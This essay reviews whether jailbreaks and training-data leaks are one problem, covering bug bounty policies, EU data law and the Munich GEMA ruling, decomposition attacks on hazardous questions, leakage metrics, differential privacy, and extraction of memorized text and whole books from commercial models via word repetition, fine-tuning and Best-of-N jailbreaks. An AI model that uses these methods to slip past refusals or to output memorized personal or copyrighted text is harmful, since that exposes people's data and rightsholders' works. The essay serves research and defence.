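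In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety work, which is concerned with the harmful consequences of a failure, from security work, which protects particular components or functions of a system, sometimes with less regard for the harm that would follow. They suggest that this distinction could clarify the debate over whether jailbreaks matter. If a jailbreak produces a recipe that is widely available in chemistry textbooks, someone concerned with consequences can reasonably consider it unimportant, while someone responsible for the safeguard can reasonably consider it a failure.

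Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that overly rigid definitions could backfire. At least for sorting reports, asking who loses something seems more useful than guessing what the attacker wanted.

### Jailbreaks that nobody would use

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argued that research on attacking language models needs better threat models. Much of the jailbreak literature grew out of research on image classifiers, in which an attacker uses heavy computation to find tiny changes that make a program mistake one object for another. With a language model, people can write adversarial inputs themselves. Yet according to the talk's abstract, the literature focuses disproportionately on attackers with advanced optimization methods,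 and researchers haven't thought carefully enough about whether the jailbreaks they find matter for safety.

According to the abstract, researchers have mostly ignored attackers who use several turns of conversation, although such attackers are very common. It adds that the success rates they report can be misleading, because developers have been moving away from judgmental refusals and many benchmarks don't reflect current safety policies. For instance, a benchmark might count any answer to a question about illegal drugs as a successful attack, even if the developer now wants the model to give basic information about overdoses.

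This partly supports the companies, since a high success rate on a poor benchmark is no reason to alert the security team. But research that ignores long conversations may also miss jailbreaks that work in practice, so the research could overstate or understate the risk.

The talk also criticized research on leaks. According to its abstract, how models handle private data in their context window (the text they are currently working with) is now a more pressing issue than whether they repeat their training data. Early work on hijacking agents also tended to assume the wrong threat models. The argument for taking leaks more seriously than jailbreaks is therefore stronger for leaks of a user's private email than for leaks of an old web page that a model has memorized.

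### What the companies accept as a vulnerability

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI vulnerabilities and a separate list of content problems. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing programme for security flaws, and Anthropic last revised its public bounty policy in May. Meta covers its language models in its general bug bounty. SpaceXAI's most detailed rules are in a file that expired in June 2026 and dates from when the company was called xAI.

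| Company | Accepts | Excludes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Rogue actions by AI products, theft of sensitive data, flaws that enable phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues | A reward programme is the wrong format for content problems |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that exposes another user's data or acts for them; reconstruction of training data | System-prompt extraction; for payment, attacks that affect only the attacker | Bounties are for flaws that affect customers' security |
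| OpenAI | Attacks that reliably hijack a victim's agent or leak their data; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information | Jailbreaks, with possible exceptions for direct harm to users that has a specific fix | Model safety issues are not separate bugs that it can fix directly |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | The public bounty is for infrastructure and code; jailbreaks have other channels |
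| Meta | Privacy and security issues in its language models, including training-data extraction | Model problems with no privacy or security issue | Reports must demonstrate a privacy or security issue |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Product flaws that affect users or employees | Attacks on oneself; jailbreaks and prompt injection go to the safety team | Payment depends on security impact |

Microsoft's rule about attacks that affect only the attacker comes from the December 2024 version of its bounty terms, and OpenAI's reason comes from its July 2024 security rules. The companies have since changed their wording, but not much of their general approach.

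Google excludes prompt injection by name but accepts reports of rogue actions and the theft of sensitive data, which prompt injection often leads to. Presumably Google wants to see a consequence before it pays. OpenAI explicitly requires one, and the attack must also work at least half the time. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without the victim clicking on anything, and one step lower if the victim has to click. This is consistent with Microsoft's (2024) advice to companies building on AI models to assume that any model can be jailbroken and to limit the damage when it happens.

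With jailbreaks excluded, the remaining problems behave much like ordinary software bugs. Brown and Jaycox write that Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider reward programme.

Extracting hidden text doesn't always count as a leak. Anthropic says that techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks", and Microsoft doesn't consider system-prompt extraction a vulnerability either. Google's older rules accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information. All three positions seem right for prompts that contain only instructions.

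The treatment of memorized data is harder to defend. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of confidential training records as important, the second-highest level, but rates it as low if the data is public. Under the December 2024 terms, reports rated low earned nothing. Google's older rules accepted reports of extraction only if the information was sensitive and non-public, and sent apparent copyright problems to another channel. Someone who got a model to reveal a private person's phone number, memorized from a public web page, would probably have earned nothing from either company, even if that person had since had the page taken down. So the companies pay mainly for leaks of information that was already secret, and they don't separate jailbreaks from leaks as neatly as the argument about victims suggests.

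Microsoft's list of content problems comes closer to the concerns about jailbreaks, because it includes weapons-related content beyond what is readily available to the public and help that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed for harmful activities. When Microsoft decides whether to investigate a report of such content, it considers how detailed the answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere. It gives these problems no severity rating, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a weapon wouldn't appear on the same scale as a leaked customer record.

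### How the law treats extracted training data

European law gives victims of a leak much more recourse than the bounty rules do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even if it was once public. People can ask a company to erase such information, complain to a regulator and claim compensation if a violation harms them. These rights extend to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any.

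The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was less generous in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or would obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

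A jailbreak can be one of those means. The Opinion has no separate rule for data that can be extracted only with a jailbreak, but people are less likely to use a jailbreak that is difficult. A prompt circulating on social media would therefore count heavily against the developer, while an attack that takes a specialist team several months might not. If the model does contain personal data, its operator also has a legal duty to keep that data secure. The model's refusal to recite a phone number could help the operator meet that duty, but its refusal to write malware could not.

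Copyright holders are another kind of victim who can have a legal claim. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and that users are responsible for the outputs. The court held instead that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself copying, that the legal exception for text and data mining didn't cover it, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs.

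The judgment was open to appeal, and a first-instance ruling doesn't bind other German courts. Courts elsewhere may well disagree. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because its weights didn't store them.

The type of prompt mattered to only part of the Munich ruling. If the lyrics are in the weights, the copying has already happened, and the output is only evidence of it. But the court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs partly because the prompts were so simple. A user who spent days forcing a text out of a model might bear more of the responsibility, but the court didn't have to decide that. OpenAI made a similar argument in the United States in February 2024, when it told a court that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products to get them to reproduce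 articles. The question matters in practice because researchers have extracted long passages of books from some commercial models without a jailbreak but needed one for others.

The board's Opinion and the Munich ruling both start from what is in the model and who has rights over it, and neither makes the use of a jailbreak decisive. This is good support for treating leaks as a separate problem. If malware from a jailbroken model encrypts a company's files, the company has a claim against the attacker and perhaps others, but the weights never contained anything that belonged to it.

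### Where to report a jailbreak

People who want jailbreaks treated as vulnerabilities argue on practical grounds that, even if misuse is a different problem, someone who discovers a dangerous jailbreak needs to report it, and a bug bounty that excludes jailbreaks may leave them with nowhere to do so.

The companies can answer that they have other channels for jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty policy gives an email address for reporting them, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays approved participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, which is more than the $30,000 that Google and Microsoft have advertised as their usual maximum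 for an AI flaw. The companies evidently don't consider every jailbreak trivial, but they prefer to choose which ones to pay for and who gets to look for them.

Independent programmes accept some of the remaining reports. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights.

This is a fair answer for universal biology jailbreaks at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it is less convincing elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found no bounty of this kind at DeepSeek. SpaceXAI gave out an address for jailbreak reports, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply after sending the company a universal jailbreak. The company's newer security page, *Trust & Security*, published under the name SpaceXSI, explains how to report vulnerabilities but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

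Reports about security, rather than misuse, can also lead to no action. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison relays a researcher's account of reporting ways to make Grok leak information through prompt injection. After several weeks of questions, xAI closed every report as "Informational".

Brown and Jaycox wrote in December 2024 that researchers kept asking Google to include jailbreaks in its programme, and that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find ways to judge their impact. Google opened its new programme ten months later but still excluded jailbreaks, advising people to report them through the feedback tools in its products. Piao and colleagues found that most of the real-world AI incidents they examined involved content safety, the area that vendors' disclosure policies cover least consistently.

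## The view that both are leaks of information the model holds

The arguments about jailbreaks so far assume that an attacker has to get past a refusal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this is often unnecessary, because the danger lies in what somebody can infer from a model's answers, whether or not any single answer is forbidden. On this view, a weapons recipe and a private fact are both information that the model holds and its developer wants to withhold, and both can leak in pieces.

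Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a swindler who wants to cheat elderly people. A model with good refusal training won't explain how to do that, but it will probably answer separate questions about which scams are common and how strangers come to trust each other, because a charity writing a warning leaflet might ask the same things. The swindler then combines the answers somewhere the developer's filters can't reach. Glukhov and colleagues call this a decomposition attack. The word "jailbreak" doesn't fit it well, since every safeguard works as designed and the developer would have been happy with each answer.

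Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two adversaries. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A model is secure if no input produces a forbidden output. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks the model anything that might help answer it. Its score is how much it learns from all the replies together.

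Privacy researchers have long studied inferential adversaries, who learn secrets from outputs that don't state them, as in membership inference. Researchers re-identified people by combining the remaining details in datasets that organizations thought they had made safe by removing names. Glukhov and colleagues think AI developers are making a similar mistake when they check answers one at a time. If so, people could still learn how to do harm from a model after its developer had fixed every jailbreak.

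### Measuring what the attacker learned

To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare its belief in the right answer before and after it questions the model. If p₀ is the belief before and p₁ the belief after, the "impermissible information leakage" is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose the forbidden question has four possible answers and the adversary starts with a pure guess, so p₀ is 0.25. After a few questions its belief in the right answer has risen to 0.80. The ratio is 3.2, the natural logarithm of 3.2 is about 1.16, and multiplying by 0.80 gives a leakage of about 0.93 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

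The logarithm alone would be a more familiar measure, but it gives the same value for some very different cases. An adversary whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 is now nearly sure of the answer, while one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009 still has almost no idea. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, so the logarithm is 2.20 for both. Multiplying by the final belief gives 1.98 nats for the first adversary and 0.02 for the second.

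The formula also gives only a small penalty when an attack misleads the attacker. If the adversary initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, becoming certain of it scores 1.39, while being pushed towards a wrong answer can't score below about −0.09. An attack that did each half the time would still average around 0.65, so a good average score doesn't mean an attacker could rely on the answers.

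### Splitting hazardous questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They picked 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the safety filter Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The victim was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with filters on its inputs and outputs. A much smaller adversary model broke each question into harmless-looking subquestions, asked the victim up to six of them in two rounds, and used its notes to answer the original question.

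For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it. The table gives the average leakage, with its standard error, and the average number of times the filters flagged an attack.

| Attack | Adversary model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
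| Decomposition | Llama-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama-8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

In biology, decomposition leaked about twice as much information as the PAIR jailbreak with either adversary, and it triggered far fewer flags. In chemistry, the difference was statistically significant only for the Llama adversary. PAIR was probably at a disadvantage because it had to get clear answers to questions that Glukhov and colleagues had selected because one of the filters flagged them. But an attacker who wants to ask a real company's model about weapons has the same difficulty.

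Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test for the conference version of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, with 744 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, four victim models and three adversaries. Decomposition again did better than PAIR. It also worked against a victim that had been through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The unlearning was far from complete, since that model still answered 38% of the full WMDP set correctly, down from 66%.

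One of PAIR's successes in this test makes the two adversaries harder to distinguish. PAIR recast a forbidden question as protective medical research, and the filters passed both the question and the reply as harmless. The adversary model still inferred the forbidden answer from the reply. A test that counted only forbidden outputs would have recorded this attack as a failure.

These experiments show that harmless-looking answers can add up, but they don't show how much a real attacker would gain. The adversaries were small models that lacked much of the relevant knowledge and had no search engine or textbook to consult. Domain experts hadn't considered the WMDP questions dangerous in themselves. The right answer was also always among the options, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to find it and then do the practical work. But a more capable adversary could presumably ask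 better questions, and Glukhov and colleagues expect that to happen as open models improve.

### Which private facts come apart

Decomposition often failed when a question asked for a single fact. In one case the adversary's "subquestion" was the original question, and Glukhov and colleagues suspect there is no good way to split it. A memorized phone number is also a single fact, and innocent questions about a stranger's job and home town don't help anyone work out the last four digits. Decomposition, the attack that best supports the leakage view, would therefore be of little use for extracting the data that people most obviously want a model to keep private.

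Other private facts can be inferred from a group of agents even though no single agent holds them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave several AI agents separate tables that were harmless individually. One might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. By questioning the agents in turn, an attacker could infer that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one, although no agent's table contained that fact.

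With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three defending models that Patil and colleagues tested blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents also had to consider what the questioner might be trying to infer, the three models blocked 89% to 97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. Letting any agent veto an answer balanced the two better, blocking 86% to 90% of sensitive questions with 66% to 70% success on harmless tasks. The attacker started with a correct plan, so a real attacker would probably do worse. Still, the problem has the same structure as the weapons questions, and defending against it involves the same kind of trade-off.

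### Differential privacy and information censorship

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can guarantee this. In their example, exact height is sensitive and a database gives the average height of women by nationality. Somebody who already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if she isn't in it.

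Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, had already proposed a narrower goal, which is to limit the extra risk that people take on by being in the data. Let M be any randomized procedure that takes in a dataset and produces outputs, such as training a model and answering questions with it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

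Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the outputs reveal very little about whether any one record was in the data. If ε is 0.1, for example, including a record can make an output at most about 11% more likely.

A survey technique shows how this works. A researcher who wants to know how many people have shoplifted asks each of them to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A shoplifter then answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure that a particular person who answered "yes" has shoplifted, but the researcher can estimate the number of shoplifters from the total number of "yes" answers. NIST publishes guidelines for evaluating guarantees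 of this kind.

Glukhov and colleagues want a comparable guarantee, which they call information censorship, for dangerous knowledge. It sets a limit, also written ε, on the average leakage about a forbidden answer. The limit must hold for any k questions the adversary might ask and for every set of starting beliefs the developer has chosen to guard against. Leakage counts only shifts in the adversary's beliefs towards a forbidden answer, so the guarantee still holds if the replies convince a would-be poisoner of something false.

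Both guarantees limit what an adversary can learn by combining outputs. However, differential privacy bounds what the outputs reveal about one training record, while information censorship bounds what they reveal about a forbidden answer, wherever the model learned it. A chemical fact that appears in a thousand textbooks doesn't depend on any one record, so a differentially private model could still output it. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn general facts while hiding individual records. It protects a phone number best if the number appears in only one record. If the number appears in ten, the guarantee weakens, because its factor grows from e^ε to e^(10ε).

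Information censorship also requires the developer to specify which answers are forbidden and what attackers might already know, which differential privacy does not. In this respect it looks more like Dalenius's original goal, with a small leak allowed. Dwork and Naor concluded that "usefulness itself" stood in the way of that goal, which is a reason to be cautious about information censorship.

### The cost to ordinary users

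Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 version includes a simple mechanism that achieves information censorship, but the guarantee could require withholding most answers. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns a blank. The probability is the permitted leakage divided by the worst average leakage that one reply could cause. If the worst case is 0.93 nats and the limit is 0.093, users get an answer one time in ten. If the same limit has to cover six questions whose leaks add up, they get an answer one time in sixty. The probability is the same for all users, whether or not they intend harm.

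A cleverer mechanism could surely do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all of them. Suppose a factory's safety officer asks an innocent question and a poisoner wants the answer to a forbidden one. The amount that the officer can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

- what the reply reveals about the forbidden answers to the poisoner's question, which censorship caps at ε
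- what it reveals about permitted answers to the poisoner's question
- how uncertain the officer's question would remain for somebody who already knew the answer to the poisoner's

The proof divides what the officer learns into a part that bears on the poisoner's question and a part that doesn't. The first two quantities cover the part that does. The third covers the rest, since what anyone can learn about a question is limited to what they don't already know.

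If both people want to know which two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, the third quantity is zero. Unless the reply reveals something about permitted answers, the officer can learn no more than ε, which is too little for a useful warning label. If the officer is asking about fire exits, the third quantity is large and the theorem hardly restricts the reply. The proof therefore shows that a safer model has to be less informative where the knowledge requested overlaps with the forbidden kind, not that it has to be worse at everything.

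Measurements suggest that how much a model's ordinary scores fall when its hazardous answers are suppressed depends a lot on the method. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 79.2% of hazardous biology questions correctly and averaged 79.7% on ordinary questions about biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. A basic form of refusal training cut the hazardous score to 1.9%, but it also cut the ordinary score to 47.9%. The paper's own method, token inoculation, lowered the hazardous score to 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and left the ordinary score at 74.2%. The tests used direct questions, so they don't measure how much an attacker could still learn by splitting those questions into smaller ones.

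*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through game theory. It begins with a chatbot that refused to help a user upset a coworker, but listed ways to do it when the user claimed to be the target. To find out whether better advice could avoid this problem, the paper models a contest in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss and an AI has to give both the same advice. Advice that lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets the attacker work it out, and he can then calculate his own best strategy fairly easily, even if he couldn't have found it unaided. So the AI can't fully help the defender in every such contest while holding anything back from the attacker.

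The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, and it rules out only complete help. In a separate model, where the AI knows facts that neither side knows, Mattsson and colleagues construct a case in which revealing some of them helps the defender but not the attacker. They also suggest getting around the theorem itself by vetting users or giving deliberately imperfect advice. Vetting requires knowing who each user is, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, find that if attackers can keep retrying from accounts a service can't connect, the service can't reliably stop split-up requests without also blocking many harmless ones.

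### Harm that isn't knowledge

The leakage view works well for advice, where the attacker lacks knowledge that the model has. It also works for personal facts, in that the formula sensibly measures how much somebody has learned. But it doesn't measure how bad it is that they learned it. Someone who knows all but seven digits of a phone number has a one in ten million chance of guessing it. Becoming certain of the number scores about 16 nats, while going from a pure guess to certainty on a four-option weapons question scores 1.39. This doesn't matter when comparing two attacks on the same question, as Glukhov and colleagues do, but a company couldn't use the score to decide whether to fix the phone number or the weapons answer first.

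Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, also tried to put different attacks on one scale. They measured how many bits each reply leaked to the attacker in system-prompt extraction, jailbreaks, and attempts to recover text that a model had supposedly unlearned. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the bits leaked per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the answers, about a hundred if they also saw the token probabilities, and a few dozen if they saw the model's full reasoning.

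The scale measures different things in the two cases, so this is not good evidence that jailbreaks and data leaks are one problem. In system-prompt extraction, the leaked information is the secret itself, while in a jailbreak it is information about whether the attack is succeeding. Kaneko and Baldwin's measure helps predict how quickly an attacker will find a working jailbreak, but it would give the same result even if the harmful answer were easy to find online.

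Malware is hard to fit into this view. Glukhov and colleagues treat a request for it as a forbidden question whose answers are all the programs that would do the job. That works for a beginner who has no idea how to write one. An expert who could write the program in a week learns almost nothing from the model but saves a week of work, which a formula based on belief doesn't measure. Capability gain seems a better measure here.

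Some outputs do harm without teaching the attacker anything. Somebody who uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate already knows that it is fake. Glukhov and colleagues list deepfakes among the threats that the yes-or-no test fails to capture, because an attacker can assemble one from acceptable parts. Their point about assembly is reasonable, but their leakage formula has nothing to measure in the finished deepfake, since it gives the attacker no new information. A threatening letter also frightens its recipient however little the sender learned from the model. For such outputs, it is more natural to check whether the model produced something forbidden.

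Even some privacy violations involve no leak in this sense. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that correct data can go to the wrong recipient or serve the wrong purpose. If a clinic's assistant uses a patient's diagnosis to choose which advertisements to send her, she has good reason to object even though the clinic has learned nothing new.

Agents make the gap wider. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for agents, each split into about six subtasks that are meant to look harmless in isolation. Splitting a task carries over easily to agents, but the harm is now a completed action, such as deleting a company's files, and the attacker may learn nothing from it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a split-up task typically does smaller harms, such as obtaining login credentials,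 several requests before the one that completes the attacker's plan.

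## Whether getting past refusals exposes training data

A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware might also get it to reproduce its training data. If so, a developer who fixes one problem has good reason to test for the other. Since 2023, researchers have tried to extract training text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other commercial models, sometimes by getting past refusals and sometimes without meeting any. The results vary a lot between models, and even between books tested on the same model.

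When an attempt to extract training data fails, an ordinary test doesn't show whether the model never memorized the text or memorized it but is being kept from outputting it.

### ChatGPT's apparent privacy

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, counted a passage as training text, rather than text the model made up, only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) exactly matched a known document. They chose this threshold after checking how much news articles newer than a large training set overlapped with it by chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

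Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, "Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. This method misses any training text that the public datasets lack. A manual web search for 494 of the outputs found matches for 150, while the datasets contained only 70.

They began with the standard attack on open models, which prompts a model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and checks whether it continues with training text. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens they collected from gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, belonged to a memorized passage. That was a lower rate than for any open model in the study, including one with just 1.3 billion parameters. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI hadn't trained for conversation, produced memorized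 text at a rate of at least 0.85%.

Nasr and colleagues then found that when they made ChatGPT repeat a single word hundreds of times, it eventually stopped repeating the word, lost its usual chat style, and produced what looked like text from random web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but roughly 3% of the tokens were memorized, a share about 150 times higher than before. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract around a gigabyte.

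They also checked whether ordinary prompting would have revealed the same text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. It produced the correct ending in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sibling model. Since ChatGPT had already produced these passages, the low score can't mean that it hadn't memorized them.

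This is good evidence that a model's training can hide memorized text without removing it. But the attack got past ChatGPT's conversational behavior, which is not quite the same as a refusal. Given a random snippet in the standard attack, ChatGPT might repeat it and then ask how it could help. Training for conversation had made it stop continuing other people's text, which would have reduced extraction even if OpenAI had never taught it to refuse anything.

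OpenAI learned of the flaw on 30 August 2023 and had 90 days to respond before publication, as a software vendor would under coordinated disclosure. The company blocked that attack, but the memorized text presumably stayed in the model's weights.

### Fine-tuning the chat behaviour away

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this work, reports 27,171 passages from the $200 attack on ChatGPT. The attack carried over poorly to other models. It didn't work on GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often dropped its normal behaviour but revealed very little training data. Gemini abandoned the repetition task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the text that followed contained passages from only 23 training documents.

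Fine-tuning worked on more models. OpenAI lets customers train its models further on their own examples, and Nasr and colleagues used this service to teach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to complete documents instead of holding a conversation. This took 1,000 examples and cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. One version used ordinary documents as examples, and the other used passages that the repetition attack had extracted from ChatGPT. They then prompted each model with 1,000 random snippets and discounted any output that came from the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained at least one memorized passage of 50 tokens.

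| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The version of Llama 2 without chat training produced memorized text in 9.64% of replies, a much higher rate than the fine-tuned chat model. Fine-tuning therefore probably prevented the extraction of some text that Llama 2 Chat had memorized.

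A fine-tuned model also lets an attacker target a specific document. Given the opening of a passage that ChatGPT was already known to have memorized, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75% of cases. The rate was about 4% for excerpts from published books. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data, so 4% is a minimum.

This attacker has more access than someone with an ordinary chat account. Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model without changing the one other customers use. But for the people whose text is exposed, it makes little difference which copy produced it.

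### Whole books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested models as sold, without fine-tuning them. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily, so the results are weak evidence of how much of a typical book could be extracted.

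In the first phase, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends randomly garbled versions of a request until one works. They allowed up to 10,000 tries and moved on to the second phase if a reply roughly matched the book's next words. They then kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without giving it any more of the book.

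Long reproductions usually contain small slips, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a more forgiving measure than an exact match, which they call near-verbatim recall. Suppose a model reproduces a 160-word passage from a story. It gets the first 70 words right, changes one, gets the next 49 right, replaces four with four others, and gets the last 36 right.

- Exact matches no more than two words apart are joined, which here gives one block of 119 words and another of 36. Any block shorter than 20 words is discarded.
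- Blocks no more than ten words apart are then joined, which gives a single block of 155 words. Any block shorter than 100 words is discarded.
- The words that remain are divided by the length of the whole text. If the story is 1,550 words long, its near-verbatim recall is 10%.

The five altered words don't count toward the score. If the model's output had permanently stopped matching the original text after 90 words, the score would be zero, even though 89 of those words were correct. The measure also ignores text that the model produces in the wrong order, so it is more likely to understate extraction than to overstate it.

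The best run recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1, also jailbroken, gave 4.0%. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 76.8% and Grok 3 gave 70.3%. The table uses slightly lower figures for the same book, taken from an appendix, so that all its rows come from one place.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (jailbroken) | GPT-4.1 (jailbroken) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
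|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | Jailbreak failed | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Most results were much lower than those for Harry Potter. Of the 45 combinations of book and model in the appendix, 34 gave 10% or less. Eight of the 11 exceptions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had refused at first. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and usually report the best run.

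Claude's refusal seems to have been the main thing protecting the text of *1984*. The model declined to continue the book, but six garbled requests were enough to get past the refusal, and the model then produced nearly all of the novel. The jailbreak also worked for *Catch-22*, after only 23 attempts, but the same model then produced just 243 matching words from a novel of about 174,000. The most likely reason for the difference is that Claude had memorized *1984* but not much of *Catch-22*, although a different prompt might have recovered more of the second book.

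GPT-4.1's low scores, including the figure of 4.0%, reflect how persistently it refused as well as how much it had memorized. It refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and resent requests that the model had refused. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and then accepted an identical one a few minutes later.

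Getting past GPT-4.1's refusal sometimes produced almost no training text. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, the model wrote scenes with the right characters and roughly the right events, but the wording was not the book's. A test that counted every compliant answer as a leak would wrongly include these scenes.

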